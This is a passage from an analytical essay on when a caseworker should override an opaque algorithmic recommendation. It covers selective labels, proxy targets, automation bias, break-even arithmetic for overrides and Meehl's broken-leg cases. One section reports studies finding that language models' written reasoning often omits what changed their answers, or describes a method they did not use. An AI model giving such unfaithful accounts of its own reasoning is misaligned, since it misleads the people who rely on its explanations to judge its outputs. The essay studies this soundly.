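Such estimates also need assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with decision-makers who saw information the algorithm lacked, and in general obtains only a partial answer. A precise answer requires, among other things, that among people with the same recorded data, the official's choice was unrelated to how they would have turned out. This is awkward to assume about caseworkers, since one reason for having them is that they sometimes know a decisive fact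 missing from the data (a *broken-leg case*).

### The wrong target

Complete records wouldn't help if they recorded the wrong thing. A system needs a target that someone can look up, so "working again" might become "three months of payroll tax within two years". This misses a man who sets up his own business, and it counts one who takes another warehouse job and injures his back in the fourth month. Guerdan and colleagues call such a target a *proxy*. Their examples are the cost of a patient's care, used as a measure of medical need, and re-arrest, used as a measure of reoffending. More data of the same kind can average out random errors in a proxy but not systematic ones, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites evidence that the relationship between offending and arrest is not random.

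The "Oracle Test", which Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare, is one way to find such problems. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the recorded target perfectly and consider what concerns would remain. For the allowance, a model that predicted payroll tax perfectly would still leave open whether three months' work counts as working again under the statute, and whether the programme had anything to do with that work.

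The system could also be trained to predict earlier caseworkers' decisions. It would then have learned which applicants tended to get the allowance, and Weitzenboeck warns that such a model reinforces past practice, including its biases. Its output would be correct only in the sense that earlier caseworkers would probably have agreed with it. A caseworker who overrode it would be departing from past practice, which could be a mistake or an improvement.

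In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) also studied bail and concluded that the judges seemed to respond to "noise" as if it were signal. This finding favours the algorithm, but they add that such tools are valuable only if their users are clear about which consequences matter and can compare each decision fairly with its alternative.

### Who is presumed right

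Debevoise & Plimpton, an American law firm, argued in 2022 that laws on human review are flawed insofar as they imply that the machine must be wrong whenever its answer differs from a human's. In the firm's example, a doctor and a machine check moles for skin cancer. Each is right about 90 per cent of the moles, but they make different mistakes. If the doctor always prevails, some cancers that the machine detected go untreated. Doing a biopsy on every mole that either one flags would produce more false alarms but miss fewer cancers.

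The firm's complaint is overstated as a description of European law. The AI Act gives the reviewer the power to override a decision, but that doesn't make her right when she uses it, just as a supreme court has the last word and sometimes gets the law wrong. However, an agency that logged every override as a corrected error, without checking any of them, would be presuming that the reviewer is right, which is what the firm objects to.

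Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, doubt that "accurate" has a clear meaning for many decisions about people. They say that whether a defendant is guilty can have a correct answer, but how long his sentence should be may not, because that depends on what punishment is for. A forecast of reoffending does not settle the sentence, because it leaves open how much weight reoffending should have, and because the sentence itself affects whether he reoffends, for instance through the training he gets in prison and the people he meets there. For such decisions, there is often "no one right answer out there in a cosmic answer key". *Judging facts, judging norms* raises a related objection to systems that predict facts in order to support judgments about norms, because predicting facts is a different task from predicting how people would judge them.

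The two sides are closer than they look, since Debevoise & Plimpton also say that many decisions have no objectively right answer, and that nobody can tell whether a refused loan would have been repaid. The firm says that letting the human prevail will sometimes produce more errors, but where there is no right answer, it can only have other effects, such as making decisions less consistent or less profitable. Solove and Matsumi have the opposite difficulty, because part of their case against human review is that people who deviate from algorithms get less accurate results, which presupposes a usable measure of accuracy. If a decision has no right answer, a reviewer who overrides the machine hasn't corrected an error either.

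The caseworker's reason for refusing the allowance therefore matters. She was pessimistic about his chance because his file was weak. That was a forecast, so if the system forecasts better than officials do, its record is evidence against her forecast. If she had agreed that his chance was 70 per cent but denied that this was "reasonable", the system's record would have been irrelevant.

### Where a wrongful override can be identified

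Decisions are easiest to check when they apply fixed rules to verifiable facts. If the allowance depended only on age, years of insurance and a certificate, an auditor could reopen the file and establish for certain whether the caseworker had overridden a correct output. But these are also the decisions that caseworkers can most easily understand, so they are less useful for studying concerns about opaque systems.

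An auditor can check an opaque system in the same way, file by file, if it estimates a fact that the decision doesn't change, such as whether an applicant lives at the address he gave. She must investigate a representative sample of both the outputs that caseworkers overrode and those they accepted, or her audit will also have a selective-labels problem.

Decisions that mostly weigh values against each other, such as how long a prison sentence should be, are at the other extreme. A higher court can still find an override unlawful, perhaps because the official ignored evidence or treated two like cases differently, but it can't find that she set aside the correct output unless the law allowed only one answer.

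The allowance is somewhere between these, along with much child protection work and the Polish sorting of job seekers. In these cases, the decision changes the outcome or prevents anyone from observing it. With good data and some assumptions, an agency might learn that about seven in ten of the people whose grants its caseworkers overrode would have gone back to work, but it could not tell from this whether the man with the back injury was one of them. It could call refusing him the allowance wrongful only if the law or a lawful policy treated a 70 per cent chance as sufficient and testing on people like him supported the 70 per cent figure.

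## What it means for a caseworker not to understand a decision

Under Premise 2, the caseworker could not understand the basis for the system's recommendation to grant the rehabilitation allowance. This can be true for different reasons, and she may know a good deal about the system without knowing how it produced this recommendation.

### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, where the information is available but the reader lacks the training to use it. The third comes from the way machine learning works and the scale at which people apply it.

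A caseworker may not understand a decision because how it was made is secret. A supplier might hide its model from competitors, or an agency might hide its fraud criteria from claimants. Disclosure removes this obstacle, and review only requires disclosing the model to the caseworker. She may also lack training. If she has test results but doesn't know what "calibrated" means, a short course would probably help.

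Neither disclosure nor training solves the problem of complexity. Suppose the caseworker had a statistics degree and the agency showed her all two hundred contributions to the man's score. She could recompute his 70 per cent chance of working again and confirm that the software had added correctly. She still couldn't give a short reason for the figure, and neither could the engineer who built the model. The agency could switch to a simpler model, but that model might be less accurate.

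An agency therefore needs to know which form of incomprehension its caseworkers face before it pays for a remedy. Publishing the code of a learned model does not help untrained staff. Disclosure and training would have mattered a great deal in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the EDPS describes. Software on the aircraft sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly, and two aircraft crashed. The pilots hesitated or struggled to override the software, partly because they had been told too little about it and had too little training.

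### Five things she might know

| What the caseworker might know | In the allowance case |
|---|---|
| The data used | Some two hundred items, including sick notes and past jobs, but nothing about his plans |
| The general method | The model estimates his chance of working again from the records of earlier applicants |
| The reasons for this output | Which of his data raised or lowered the estimate, and by how much |
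| The error rate | How often the system's recommendations turned out wrong in tests |
| Where the system fails | The kinds of applicant for whom errors are much more common |

The only thing the system's complexity prevents the caseworker from understanding is why it produced this output. The agency could explain the rest in a page or two, if someone has measured the system's errors.

Suppose a panel of experts independently decides 1,000 recent applications, and the system's recommendation is wrong in 50 of them. Thirty of those errors concern the 100 applicants who used to be self-employed, because the payroll data miss much of their work. Among the other 900 applicants, the system is wrong about 20, or about 2 per cent. The man with the back injury has always been an employee. The caseworker checks that the system has recorded his nine-year job correctly and finds no important fact missing.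 She now has good grounds to rely on the recommendation without knowing how the system reached it. If the next applicant is a former shopkeeper, she has good grounds to doubt the recommendation, even though she understands it no better than the first one.

Knowing the reasons for an output would be less useful on its own. If the system raised the man's estimate because he lives near a clinic, the caseworker might find that reason sensible, but she couldn't tell from it whether living near a clinic helps people return to work.

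In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, Charlotte Barot (2024) writes that decision-makers need the tools and knowledge to determine when to follow a recommendation. The caseworker could meet this standard with the error figures for employees and the self-employed. Barot also writes that combined human and machine decisions only work if the human can "fully assess" the output. This second standard is too strict if it means retracing how the output arose, and the first is better.

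Using a system every day may not give a caseworker this knowledge. Barot describes a study of psychiatric treatment decisions in which clinicians who were more familiar with the system followed its recommendations less often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong.

Test results also leave gaps, because an agency can only warn staff about failures that somebody has looked for. The EDPS wants systems to provide confidence scores and to alert an official when a case doesn't fit, for example when an applicant's income records conflict with his declared income. But it warns that systems often can't assess their own limits reliably. A caseworker therefore can't assume that a file without an alert is ordinary.

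### Bainbridge's argument

Even a caseworker with good error figures may fall back on how an output looks to her. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why, using the example of operators who watch over automated industrial plants. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator.
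2. They then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working properly.
3. The computer works faster than he does, takes more factors into account and applies more exact criteria, so he can't check in real time that it is following its rules.
4. He can therefore only judge whether its decisions seem "acceptable".
5. But if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why his judgement should decide which results to accept.

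Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

Speed matters less in a benefits office, where a caseworker can spend an afternoon on a file. She can use that time to check each step herself if the system applies written rules, but more time doesn't help her understand a learned model's decision.

At the fourth step, the caseworker moves from being confused about the allowance to judging it wrong. She asks whether the grant is acceptable, and her only standard is what she would have decided from the same file. Because she would have refused, she now sees the grant as a mistake, treating her failure to find a reason for it as evidence that there isn't one.

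If a colleague had made the decision, the caseworker could have found out where they disagreed. They might have agreed about the injury and differed only over the gaps in his employment. Bainbridge saw that opaque automation makes this impossible, because an operator who disagrees with the computer can't trace back through its decision to see how much of it he agrees with. She thought that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods they can follow, even if these are not the most efficient.

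Judging by acceptability can remove the benefit of an automated system. In the earlier example, the system gets 90 files in 100 right and the caseworker gets 80. If their mistakes are independent and the only options are to grant or to refuse, they will disagree on 26 files on average. The system will be right on 18 of these and the caseworker on 8. The agency bought the system to get those 18 files right, but the system's decision on each of them looks wrong to the caseworker. If she overrides every output that differs from her own view, the agency gets 80 correct decisions, the same number as without the system.

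This calculation assumes that the system really is better. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's first step and adds that the machine may do the job "more reliably, or cheaper". If an agency bought its system mainly to save money, the fifth step doesn't follow, because the caseworker's judgement may be as good as the system's. Her sense that an output looks wrong then deserves more weight. Acceptability is also a good test for gross errors, such as an allowance for someone who has died.

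A caseworker's sense of what is acceptable can deteriorate, too. Bainbridge pointed out that people learn a process by controlling it and seeing the results. The first people to monitor automated plants had gained their skills by running plants manually, but she doubted that later generations would have those skills. Similarly, a caseworker who has never decided a rehabilitation case from scratch has little to compare the system's output with.

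Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She used the story to show how much skill matters to people's sense of their work, and didn't suggest that the operators found the controls hard to understand. Caseworkers may likewise override an opaque system because using their own skill matters to them. If so, explaining its outputs to them would change little.

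### Why the same gap can produce deference

Zerilli and colleagues build on Bainbridge's argument in their account of the *control problem*, the complacency of people who supervise a reliable system. They distinguish four difficulties. The supervisor can't match the machine's processing power (the capacity problem), and she can't keep her attention on a process where little happens. She may come to assume that the system won't fail, and her skills decline with disuse.

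Zerilli and colleagues concentrate on the caseworker's attitude. Experts and novices alike stay alert when a system is visibly poor but relax when it works well most of the time. The danger is greatest when a system is reliable enough to be trusted but still makes mistakes that matter. Near-perfect systems also make people complacent, but this does little harm because there are few errors to miss. Zerilli and colleagues therefore advise against using automated tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people at the task.

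Their account starts from the same gap in capacity as the worry about the allowance but predicts the opposite mistake. The difference may lie in what the supervisor sees. Someone in a partly automated car watches it stay in its lane for hours. A caseworker seldom gets such feedback, least of all about the people she refuses, so she has less opportunity to become complacent through experience or to discover that some odd-looking recommendations were right. This is only a conjecture, and staff might become complacent without any experience if their agency published the system's success rate.

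Testing caseworkers with planted errors, as in the Dutch suggestion, might help them catch real errors but also make them more suspicious of correct outputs. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

### The Norwegian sick-leave model

NAV, the Norwegian labour and welfare agency, tried to address both risks when it designed a tool for its advisers. By the 26th week of someone's sick leave, NAV must hold a meeting with the person, the employer and whoever certified the illness (usually a doctor), unless a meeting seems obviously unnecessary. It must decide by week 17 whether to call one. NAV suspected it was holding too many and built a machine-learning model to predict how long each person would remain on sick leave.

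The national data protection authority, Datatilsynet, examined the project with NAV and published the results in *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022). In an early design, the adviser sees the recommendation with three factors that point to a longer absence and three that point to a shorter one. She also sees whether the employer and the person on sick leave want a meeting, and she makes the decision herself.

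Datatilsynet was concerned that an adviser with many cases a day might assume the algorithm must know best because it has so much data, and that a new employee might find it especially hard to disagree. It was also concerned that advisers might find the recommendations strange and stop using them, which would defeat the purpose of the tool. The tool was almost ready for use, but the regulator doubted that NAV had a legal basis for developing the model from old sick-leave records, so the report can't show whether advisers would have deferred to the recommendations or ignored them.

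Datatilsynet's English summary, *NAV*, calls advisers' trust in the algorithm "essential". It calls insight into how the model works "important" for evaluating a prediction independently, whether or not the adviser then follows it, but doesn't say that independent judgement is impossible without that insight. The two aims could also conflict, because advisers might trust the algorithm without having the insight to know when they shouldn't.

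The report also gives an example of useful knowledge that has little to do with the reasons for an output. Datatilsynet notes that a pregnant woman may be on long-term sick leave and still obviously not need a meeting. The same may be true of someone with a partial disability pension who is moving towards a full one. In such cases the prediction of a long absence can be correct while the recommendation to hold a meeting is wrong. An adviser who knows this can confidently override the recommendation, even if she does not know how the model predicted the length of the absence.

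A list of the three largest factors on each side of a prediction may help the caseworker less than it seems to. If the prediction depends on two hundred small contributions, those six might account for only a fraction of it. Datatilsynet describes a trade-off between a more accurate technical explanation and a less accurate one that people can understand. It adds that explanations may come to look standardised over time and give advisers little guidance.

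### Explanations from a language model

An agency could now give the caseworker a page of fluent prose instead of six factors. A language model might write that the man's long, steady employment, his treatable injury and the nearby clinic give him a reasonable prospect of working again. She would probably find this much easier to accept than a bare recommendation. But the text lets her understand the output only if it is *faithful*, meaning it describes what actually produced the result.

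In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned it in about 25 per cent of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a reader could not treat length as a good sign. Both models have since been replaced, and quiz questions with planted hints differ greatly from benefit files, so the percentages may not apply to an agency's system today. But the experiment shows that a model can give detailed reasoning and still leave out what changed its answer.

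A faulty explanation may contain no mistake that a reader could spot. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum, and another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

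In a benefits office, the language model that writes the explanation may not be the system that made the recommendation. If another model calculated the man's 70 per cent, the language model can't accurately explain how unless the agency gives it the two hundred contributions. Even then, it would have to leave most of them out to keep the explanation short enough for anyone to read. A short text can't fully explain a result that depends on many small factors, however honestly someone designs the software.

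An unfaithful explanation can still be a good argument. The caseworker can check in the file that the man held one job for nine years and that his doctor expects the injury to improve. If these facts are enough under the statute, she has a sound reason to grant the allowance and understands why that decision is right, even if she doesn't understand why the system recommended it.

A language model can argue as fluently for a wrong recommendation as for a right one. An agency could test for this by having the model argue for approval and for refusal from the same file, then giving each version to a different group of caseworkers. If both groups are equally convinced, the arguments are persuading them without helping them tell a correct recommendation from a wrong one.

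## When a caseworker should override a decision she cannot follow

A caseworker who can't tell from the file, or from a fluent explanation, whether a recommendation is right still has to confirm it or change it. Giving her that choice reduces errors only if she fixes more decisions than she spoils, which is hard when the software is accurate.

### The break-even point

Assume that the only options are to grant and to refuse. Let $e$ be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, $d$ the caseworker's detection rate and $w$ her wrongful-override rate. Out of all cases, she corrects a share $ed$ and spoils a share $(1-e)w$, so review reduces the number of errors only if

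$$e\,d > (1-e)\,w.$$

Suppose the system decides 1,000 cases and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. The caseworker catches 40 per cent of the 50 errors, which is 20, but she also overrides 4 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, which is 38. The 30 errors she misses and the 38 she introduces make 68 wrong decisions, compared with 50 from the software alone. She does harm even though she leaves 96 per cent of the correct decisions alone, because there are nineteen correct decisions for every wrong one. To break even, she would have to override only about 2.1 per cent of the correct decisions.

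A more accurate system leaves her even less room for wrongful overrides. If only 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, a thousand cases contain ten errors. She catches four, so she breaks even at a wrongful-override rate of 0.4 per cent. Review can therefore start to do more harm than good after an agency improves its software, even if the staff and procedure stay the same.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, state the same condition in terms of overrides. When a person's judgement prevails over the algorithm's, the algorithm must be wrong more than half the time. They prove that this requirement is necessary and sufficient for the pair to do better than either alone, provided that the algorithm is more accurate than the person and that, whenever the two agree, the final decision is the answer they agree on.

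They then looked at seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and decided again. In one study, 12 radiologists classified knee injuries from MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI system that was wrong about a fifth of the time. By the published counts, the radiologists rejected 66 per cent of its wrong answers but also 20 per cent of its correct ones, so they corrected 203 errors and introduced 249. In another study, 21 endoscopists examined video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI tool that was wrong more often, in 27 per cent of cases. The endoscopists caught only 42 per cent of its errors but rejected just 5.5 per cent of its correct answers, so they corrected 1,199 errors and introduced 424.

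In four of the seven studies, the clinicians' final decisions were less accurate than the AI's answers, apparently because the clinicians overrode the AI too often. In all four, Campagner and colleagues counted far more cases where clinicians stuck to a wrong diagnosis against correct advice than cases where they gave up a right diagnosis for wrong advice (238 against 21 in the knee study). They nonetheless call the lower accuracy a "dominance trap" and suggest that people come to rely too much on a strong AI and stop correcting it.

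Whether review looks successful also depends on what it is compared with. The radiologists scored 76 per cent alone and 77 per cent with advice, while the AI scored 80 per cent. A hospital would report a small improvement if it compared the radiologists' results with and without advice, but a loss if it compared their advised results with the AI's.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Counting errors treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant as equally bad. Most people would probably say that refusing the rehabilitation allowance to someone entitled to it is worse than paying for a programme that fails. When the caseworker reviews the system's grants, each error she corrects saves $W$, the harm of a wrongful grant, and each wrongful override costs $L$, the harm of a wrongful refusal, so review reduces harm only if

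$$e\,d\,W > (1-e)\,w\,L.$$

For refusals, $W$ and $L$ change places. (The three rates may also differ between grants and refusals, so an agency should measure them separately.)

If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful grant, and the error and detection rates stay at 5 and 40 per cent, the break-even rate of wrongful overrides falls to about 1.05 per cent for grants and rises to about 4.2 per cent for refusals. A caseworker whose wrongful override rate is 4 per cent then does slightly more good than harm when she reviews refusals, but almost four times as much harm as good when she reviews grants, as in the case of the man with the back injury.

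### The odds in a single file

To decide a particular case, she needs the chance that this output is wrong given what she has noticed about it, which these averages don't provide. She can work it out with *Bayes' rule*. She starts with the odds that an output is wrong, which are 1 to 19 if the system errs 5 per cent of the time. She then multiplies them by how many times as often she would notice such a thing when an output is wrong as when it is right.

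Suppose a caseworker disagrees with a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, while she is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 files, only the system is right in 190 and only she is right in 40, so they disagree on 230. Her disagreement therefore raises the chance that the system is wrong from 5 to about 17 per cent. That justifies a second look at the file, but if she overrides, she will usually be wrong. If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should follow her own view only on the kinds of file where she is more accurate than the system.

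Those may well exist. In the invented test of 1,000 applications, the system was wrong about 30 of the 100 formerly self-employed people and 20 of the other 900. Suppose the caseworker is right about 80 per cent of both groups, and her errors are again independent of the system's. When they disagree about someone like the man with the back injury, who was always an employee, the system is right about 92 per cent of the time. When they disagree about a former shopkeeper, she is right about 63 per cent of the time. So she should keep the system's output for the employee and, if the two mistakes are equally bad, override it for the shopkeeper.

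A caseworker's failure to understand an output is evidence of error only if wrong outputs are harder to follow than correct ones. Suppose 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, and she can't follow 30 per cent of the correct ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Among 1,000 outputs, she would be unable to follow 285 correct ones and 30 wrong ones. An output she can't follow would then have about a 9.5 per cent chance of being wrong, nearly double the ordinary rate, but if she overrode all 315 she would spoil more than nine correct decisions for each wrong one she corrected. She would have to find wrong outputs impossible to follow 19 times as often as correct ones before the chance of error reached one half.

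If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful grant, granting does less harm on average as long as the grant has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. She should therefore overturn a grant only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds two thirds, which would require wrong outputs to baffle her 38 times as often as correct ones. For a refusal, the threshold is one third, and wrong outputs would have to baffle her only nine and a half times as often as correct ones.

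Whether wrong outputs are harder to follow than correct ones probably depends on the system. When software applies written rules, an error often shows up as a step that makes no sense. With a learned model, every output may be about equally obscure, in which case a caseworker's confusion is no evidence of an error. Correct outputs could even be harder to follow, since the ones that make the system worth having often look strange to an official. An agency could find out by asking caseworkers to mark the outputs that baffle them, then comparing the error rates of marked and unmarked outputs in an audited sample.

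A caseworker can also count the same evidence twice. In the allowance case, she disagreed with the grant and couldn't see a reason for it, but both reactions came from the same weak-looking file, so the second added little to the first. Even if they had been separate signals, together they would have raised the chance of error to only about 30 per cent, which is not enough to justify an override.

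### Judging better and overriding less

Two caseworkers can have different override rates because one is better at spotting errors, or only because one is more willing to act on a doubt. Signal detection theory, which Langer and colleagues apply to oversight, separates these two causes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a paper on how people use AI advice, defines *sensitivity* as the ability to distinguish signal from noise and the *criterion* as the amount of evidence a person requires before acting.

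The standard version of the theory assumes that the strength of a reviewer's sense that something is wrong follows a bell curve, with a higher average for wrong outputs than for correct ones and the same spread for both. On that assumption, we can calculate the caseworker's sensitivity from a detection rate of 40 per cent and a wrongful-override rate of 4 per cent, then work out what she would achieve with the same sensitivity and a different criterion. The figures are for 1,000 cases with 50 errors.

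| Readiness to override | Wrongful-override rate | Detection rate | Errors corrected | Errors created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 74% | 37 | 190 |
| As in the example | 4% | 40% | 20 | 38 |
| Low | 1% | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Very low | 0.3% | 11% | 5 | 3 |

If the caseworker overrides much more rarely, she goes from a net loss of 18 correct decisions to a net gain of about two. This mostly prevents harm, because she still lets 45 of the 50 errors stand. To do much good, she needs to judge better which outputs are wrong. If she could catch 80 per cent of the errors while overriding 1 per cent of the correct outputs, review would reduce the number of errors by about 30. Knowing where the system fails might make this possible, but being more willing to override would not.

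Total accuracy does not show this difference. A caseworker who corrects 20 errors and creates 20 others leaves the agency with 950 correct decisions, as many as one who never overrides, but some of the people wronged are different. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* criticises evaluations of AI tools for measuring only accuracy and how often people agree with the output.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people rightly and wrongly reject AI advice, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. When correct advice contradicted people's own judgement, they adopted it in only 34 per cent of cases. When wrong advice contradicted them, they kept their own correct answer in 80 per cent. They could therefore tell good advice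 from bad to some extent, but mostly they stuck to what they already thought. Correct advice contradicted them in about 21 per cent of all cases, and wrong advice contradicted their correct answers in about 13 per cent. In every 100 cases, people therefore rejected the AI's advice wrongly about 14 times and rightly about 10 times.

The remedy depended on the task. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time, while the AI was right 87 per cent. They could have gained a lot by taking more of its advice, even without getting better at judging it. People who classified book reviews as positive or negative were right 88 per cent of the time, and the AI was right 84 per cent. They were already about as willing to accept advice as to reject it, but to match a procedure in which a second person settles disagreements, they would have had to become much better at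 telling good advice from bad. Few of the people in these experiments were deciding anything like a benefit claim, so the percentages may not apply to caseworkers.

The distinction also matters for the AI Act, which requires makers of AI systems to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, sees a considerable risk that makers will meet this duty with a mere notice telling reviewers about the bias. Such a notice doesn't tell reviewers which outputs are wrong, so if it changes anything, it is probably the criterion. The analysis warns that systematic overcorrection could create a bias against AI outputs. It adds that makers may have an incentive to encourage this, because overcorrecting seems closer to the law's purpose of reducing risk than undercorrecting. Overcorrection would move the caseworker towards the top row of the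 table.

### Broken legs

The dispute over when an expert should overrule a formula is much older than machine learning. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared *clinical* prediction, in which an expert weighs up a case in her head, with *statistical* prediction, in which a formula or table does the weighing. In each of the about twenty studies he had, the statistical method did at least as well as the experts. In one comparison, the equation's inputs were the kind of vague impressions that psychiatric staff formed in their daily work, and the equation still did markedly better than the staff. The staff seem to have been better at observing than at combining their observations.

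Another psychologist, Gordon Allport, had objected in 1942 that we can't learn anything about an individual from such statistics. If 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. Whether he will reoffend is already certain, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could predict it. Meehl agreed that every case is unique, but nobody who has to make the prediction knows all the causes. Someone who predicts that each of 100 such boys will reoffend is right about 80 times, and an expert who makes exceptions has to choose them well enough to be right more often.

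A caseworker can override a recommendation she doesn't understand if she knows that it left out a fact that all but settles the matter. These are called broken-leg cases, after Meehl's example of a formula that gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight. Somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, so nobody sensible would stick with the 90 per cent. Similarly, if a surgeon's letter arrived this morning saying that the man with the back injury will never be fit for any work, the caseworker can justifiably refuse the allowance, even if she can't tell how the recommendation was reached.

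A false exception can feel just like a real one. In *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (Supporting Families, 2019), Thea Snow invents a London social worker, Molly, who decides which calls about children need investigation. In one story, the tool rates a child who has missed a week of school as low risk. Molly phones the mother, who is so erratic that Molly suspects acute psychosis, which she has seen only a few times in 20 years, and she escalates the case. In another story, a neighbour reports shouting, slammed doors and crying children. The tool rates this case as low risk too, but Molly escalates it because she heard that morning about a child who died after officials had dismissed similar reports. Her first decision rests on something she learned about the family that a statistical tool would probably miss, while her second rests on what happened to a different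 family.

In 1989, Meehl and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, reviewed what happens when clinicians may overrule a formula as they see fit. They concluded that clinicians find too many exceptions and wrongly change more predictions than they rightly change. The psychologists added that clinicians who overrode the formula more sparingly might gain an advantage, though nobody had studied this properly.

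A conscientious caseworker could easily make this mistake, because almost every file contains something unusual if she reads it closely, and the system may already have allowed for it. She saw the man's patchy employment record as a special weakness, but the model had the same record among its two hundred data points, so treating it as a reason to override meant counting it again. She needs to know whether the system had a fact before she relies on it, so even a plain list of the data used can prevent some wrongful overrides.

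In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout turn the findings into what they call the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling. According to this rule, statistical rules are at least as reliable as human experts at social prediction, and typically more so, when both use the same evidence. The Golden Rule therefore doesn't apply to broken-leg cases, where the expert has evidence the statistical rule lacks. The caseworker in the allowance example had no such evidence. She had the same file as the system and could take in less of it, so if the Golden Rule covers a system like hers, she should have signed.

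Some officials do better than this literature would predict. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that child-welfare call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a risk score when a technical fault had distorted it. They could tell bad scores from good ones, at least to some degree. But the break-even test demands more than overriding wrong outputs more often than right ones. It can also be written as

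$$\frac{d}{w} > \frac{1-e}{e}.$$

If a system errs 5 per cent of the time, reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one for their overrides to correct more errors than they introduce. If it errs 30 per cent of the time, being two and a half times as likely is enough. Reviewers who have some skill at spotting errors can therefore still make the results of a very accurate system worse.

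### Where the arithmetic misleads

The 83 per cent figure assumed that the caseworker and the system make their mistakes independently. They may not. If the model learned from her office's past decisions, both may misjudge the same people. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals*, a preprint, give the example of two radiologists who trained at the same institution and use the same rules of thumb. If the caseworker is wrong with probability $h$ and the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong about the same file is

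$$he + \rho\sqrt{h(1-h)\,e(1-e)}.$$

With $h$ at 20 per cent, $e$ at 5 per cent and no correlation, the chance that both are wrong on the same file is 1 per cent. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 3.6 per cent. The system is then right in about 92 per cent of their disagreements, so she has even less reason to override. Their agreement is also less reassuring, because the chance that an agreed decision is wrong rises from 1.3 to 4.4 per cent. If the two never erred on the same file, the system would still be right in 80 per cent of their disagreements. The case for deferring in a disagreement therefore depends on the two accuracy figures and not much on whether the errors are independent.

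Those figures are averages, and her 80 per cent may combine files she has only read with people she has met. The call workers in Fogliato and colleagues' study knew what the caller had said, while the tool used administrative records. Suppose an interview makes the allowance caseworker 98 per cent reliable about one applicant, while the system stays at 95. If they disagree, she is right about 72 per cent of the time. But she may also feel 98 per cent sure after an interview that taught her very little. Her private information also makes her overrides hard to audit. Someone who checks them against the recorded data alone may conclude that she treated two identical applicants differently, when she knew something unrecorded about one of them.

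The least reliable number is often the system's error rate, since agencies may never see how refused applicants would have done. With a detection rate of 40 per cent and a wrongful-override rate of 4 per cent, review corrects as many errors as it creates when the system errs about 9 per cent of the time. If the agency believes the system errs 5 per cent of the time, review will look harmful. But if the true rate is 15 per cent, the caseworker corrects 60 errors in 1,000 cases and creates 34, so review is worth having. An agency that can only place the rate between 3 and 20 per cent can't tell from this formula whether to discourage overrides.

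The error rate can also change overnight, for example when a data feed breaks or the law is amended. The advice that overrides should be very rare suits a system that still works as it did in testing. A caseworker who has learned to sign whatever she can't follow will probably keep signing after a fault appears. A sudden cluster of overrides may be the first sign of the fault, a benefit the formula leaves out.

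Finally, every rate in the formula depends on what counts as an error, and people may want decisions to do more than avoid errors. Fogliato and colleagues found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in the decisions call workers made with the tool than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone. Suppose reviewers narrowed such gaps but slightly raised the number of wrong decisions. The break-even test would count their work as a loss, but an official could accept that calculation and still think the smaller gaps were worth the extra errors. The test also gives no weight to whether anybody can tell the applicant why he was refused, and some would set aside even a correct decision if nobody could explain it to him.

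## Whether lack of understanding makes people reject correct outputs

According to premise 3, the caseworker refused the rehabilitation allowance because she could not follow the recommendation. Psychologists have often seen people turn down good advice from a computer, but that evidence supports the premise only if people who understand the advice turn it down less often.

### People who had seen the model fail

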